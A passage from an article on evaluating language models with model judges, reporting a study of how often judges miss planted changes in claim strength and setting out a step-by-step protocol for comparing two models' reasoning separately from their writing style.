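Model judges often miss such changes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly" to "exactly". Four judges then decided whether each passage still meant the same thing. In a second test, Gemma 4 31B also reworded the rest of the passage, with instructions to keep all its facts and qualifications. A third test used the same rewrites but gave the judges a checklist covering facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how often the judges wrongly approved the altered passages.

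| Judge | One change only | Change within a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek approved one rewrite despite flagging a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When given the checklist, it rejected the same text.

The checklist is useful and takes few resources, but it may be too strict. GLM used it to reject 8 of 77 passages whose only change was a new heading. Kaliutau did not test it on complete rewrites that kept the meaning. Such rewrites may be hard to produce, since 20 of the 24 Gemma rewrites reviewed had a possible change of meaning besides the planted one.

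Added content may be easier to detect. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), two people and a model judge largely agreed on which of 50 polished reviews contained new points.

### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A or B reasons better about the question "Should our town make its buses free?" A usually answers in lists and B in prose. The following procedure separates the quality of each argument from its presentation.

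1. Send both models exactly that question in a new conversation, with no persona or format request and the same length limit. Collect five answers from each, since a single answer may be unusually good or bad.

2. Have a third model write every answer in two new versions, one in prose and one as a list. Tell it to keep every claim, reason, qualification and connecting word such as "because", and not to add or correct anything.

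3. Have a person compare each version with the original, using Kaliutau's checklist. Change a word such as "some" to "all" in a few extra copies to see whether the checker notices. Redo any version that fails.

4. Check the answers' factual claims once, and give the judges the same list of false claims for both versions of an answer. A wrong figure for the cost of free buses should count equally in prose and in a list.

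5. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and give them to several judges, including people who know about public transport. Each judge should see only one version of any answer, and equal numbers from each model and in each style.

6. Ask these judges to score validity, used loosely here for reasoning quality. Have a separate group score the readability of the original answers, because the third model chose the wording of the new versions.

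The validity judges could receive this instruction:

> Identify the conclusion and the reasons given for it. Leave out any reason on the list of false claims. Then describe the weakest step in the argument, and score from 1 to 10 how well the remaining reasons support the conclusion.

Suppose these are the average validity scores:

| Model | Prose | List | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
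| B | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

If the evaluator had compared only A's lists with B's prose, the models would have tied at 7.0. When both use the same style, B leads by 1.0 point in prose and 0.4 in lists, for an average lead of 0.7. If A's original answers score 8.1 for readability and B's score 6.4, the evaluator can report that B argues better and A is easier to read. Adding the reasoning and readability scores would hide this difference.

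Lists also scored 0.7 points higher than prose for validity on average. This could be style bias, or the lists may have helped judges follow the argument. The planted-error test suggested earlier for structured analyses would help to distinguish these two explanations.

So far, B's lead applies only to the question about free buses. To find out whether B reasons better in general, the evaluator would need to repeat the procedure on many questions and treat B's lead on each as one observation. More answers about free buses would make the estimate for that question more precise, but would not show how B does on other subjects.
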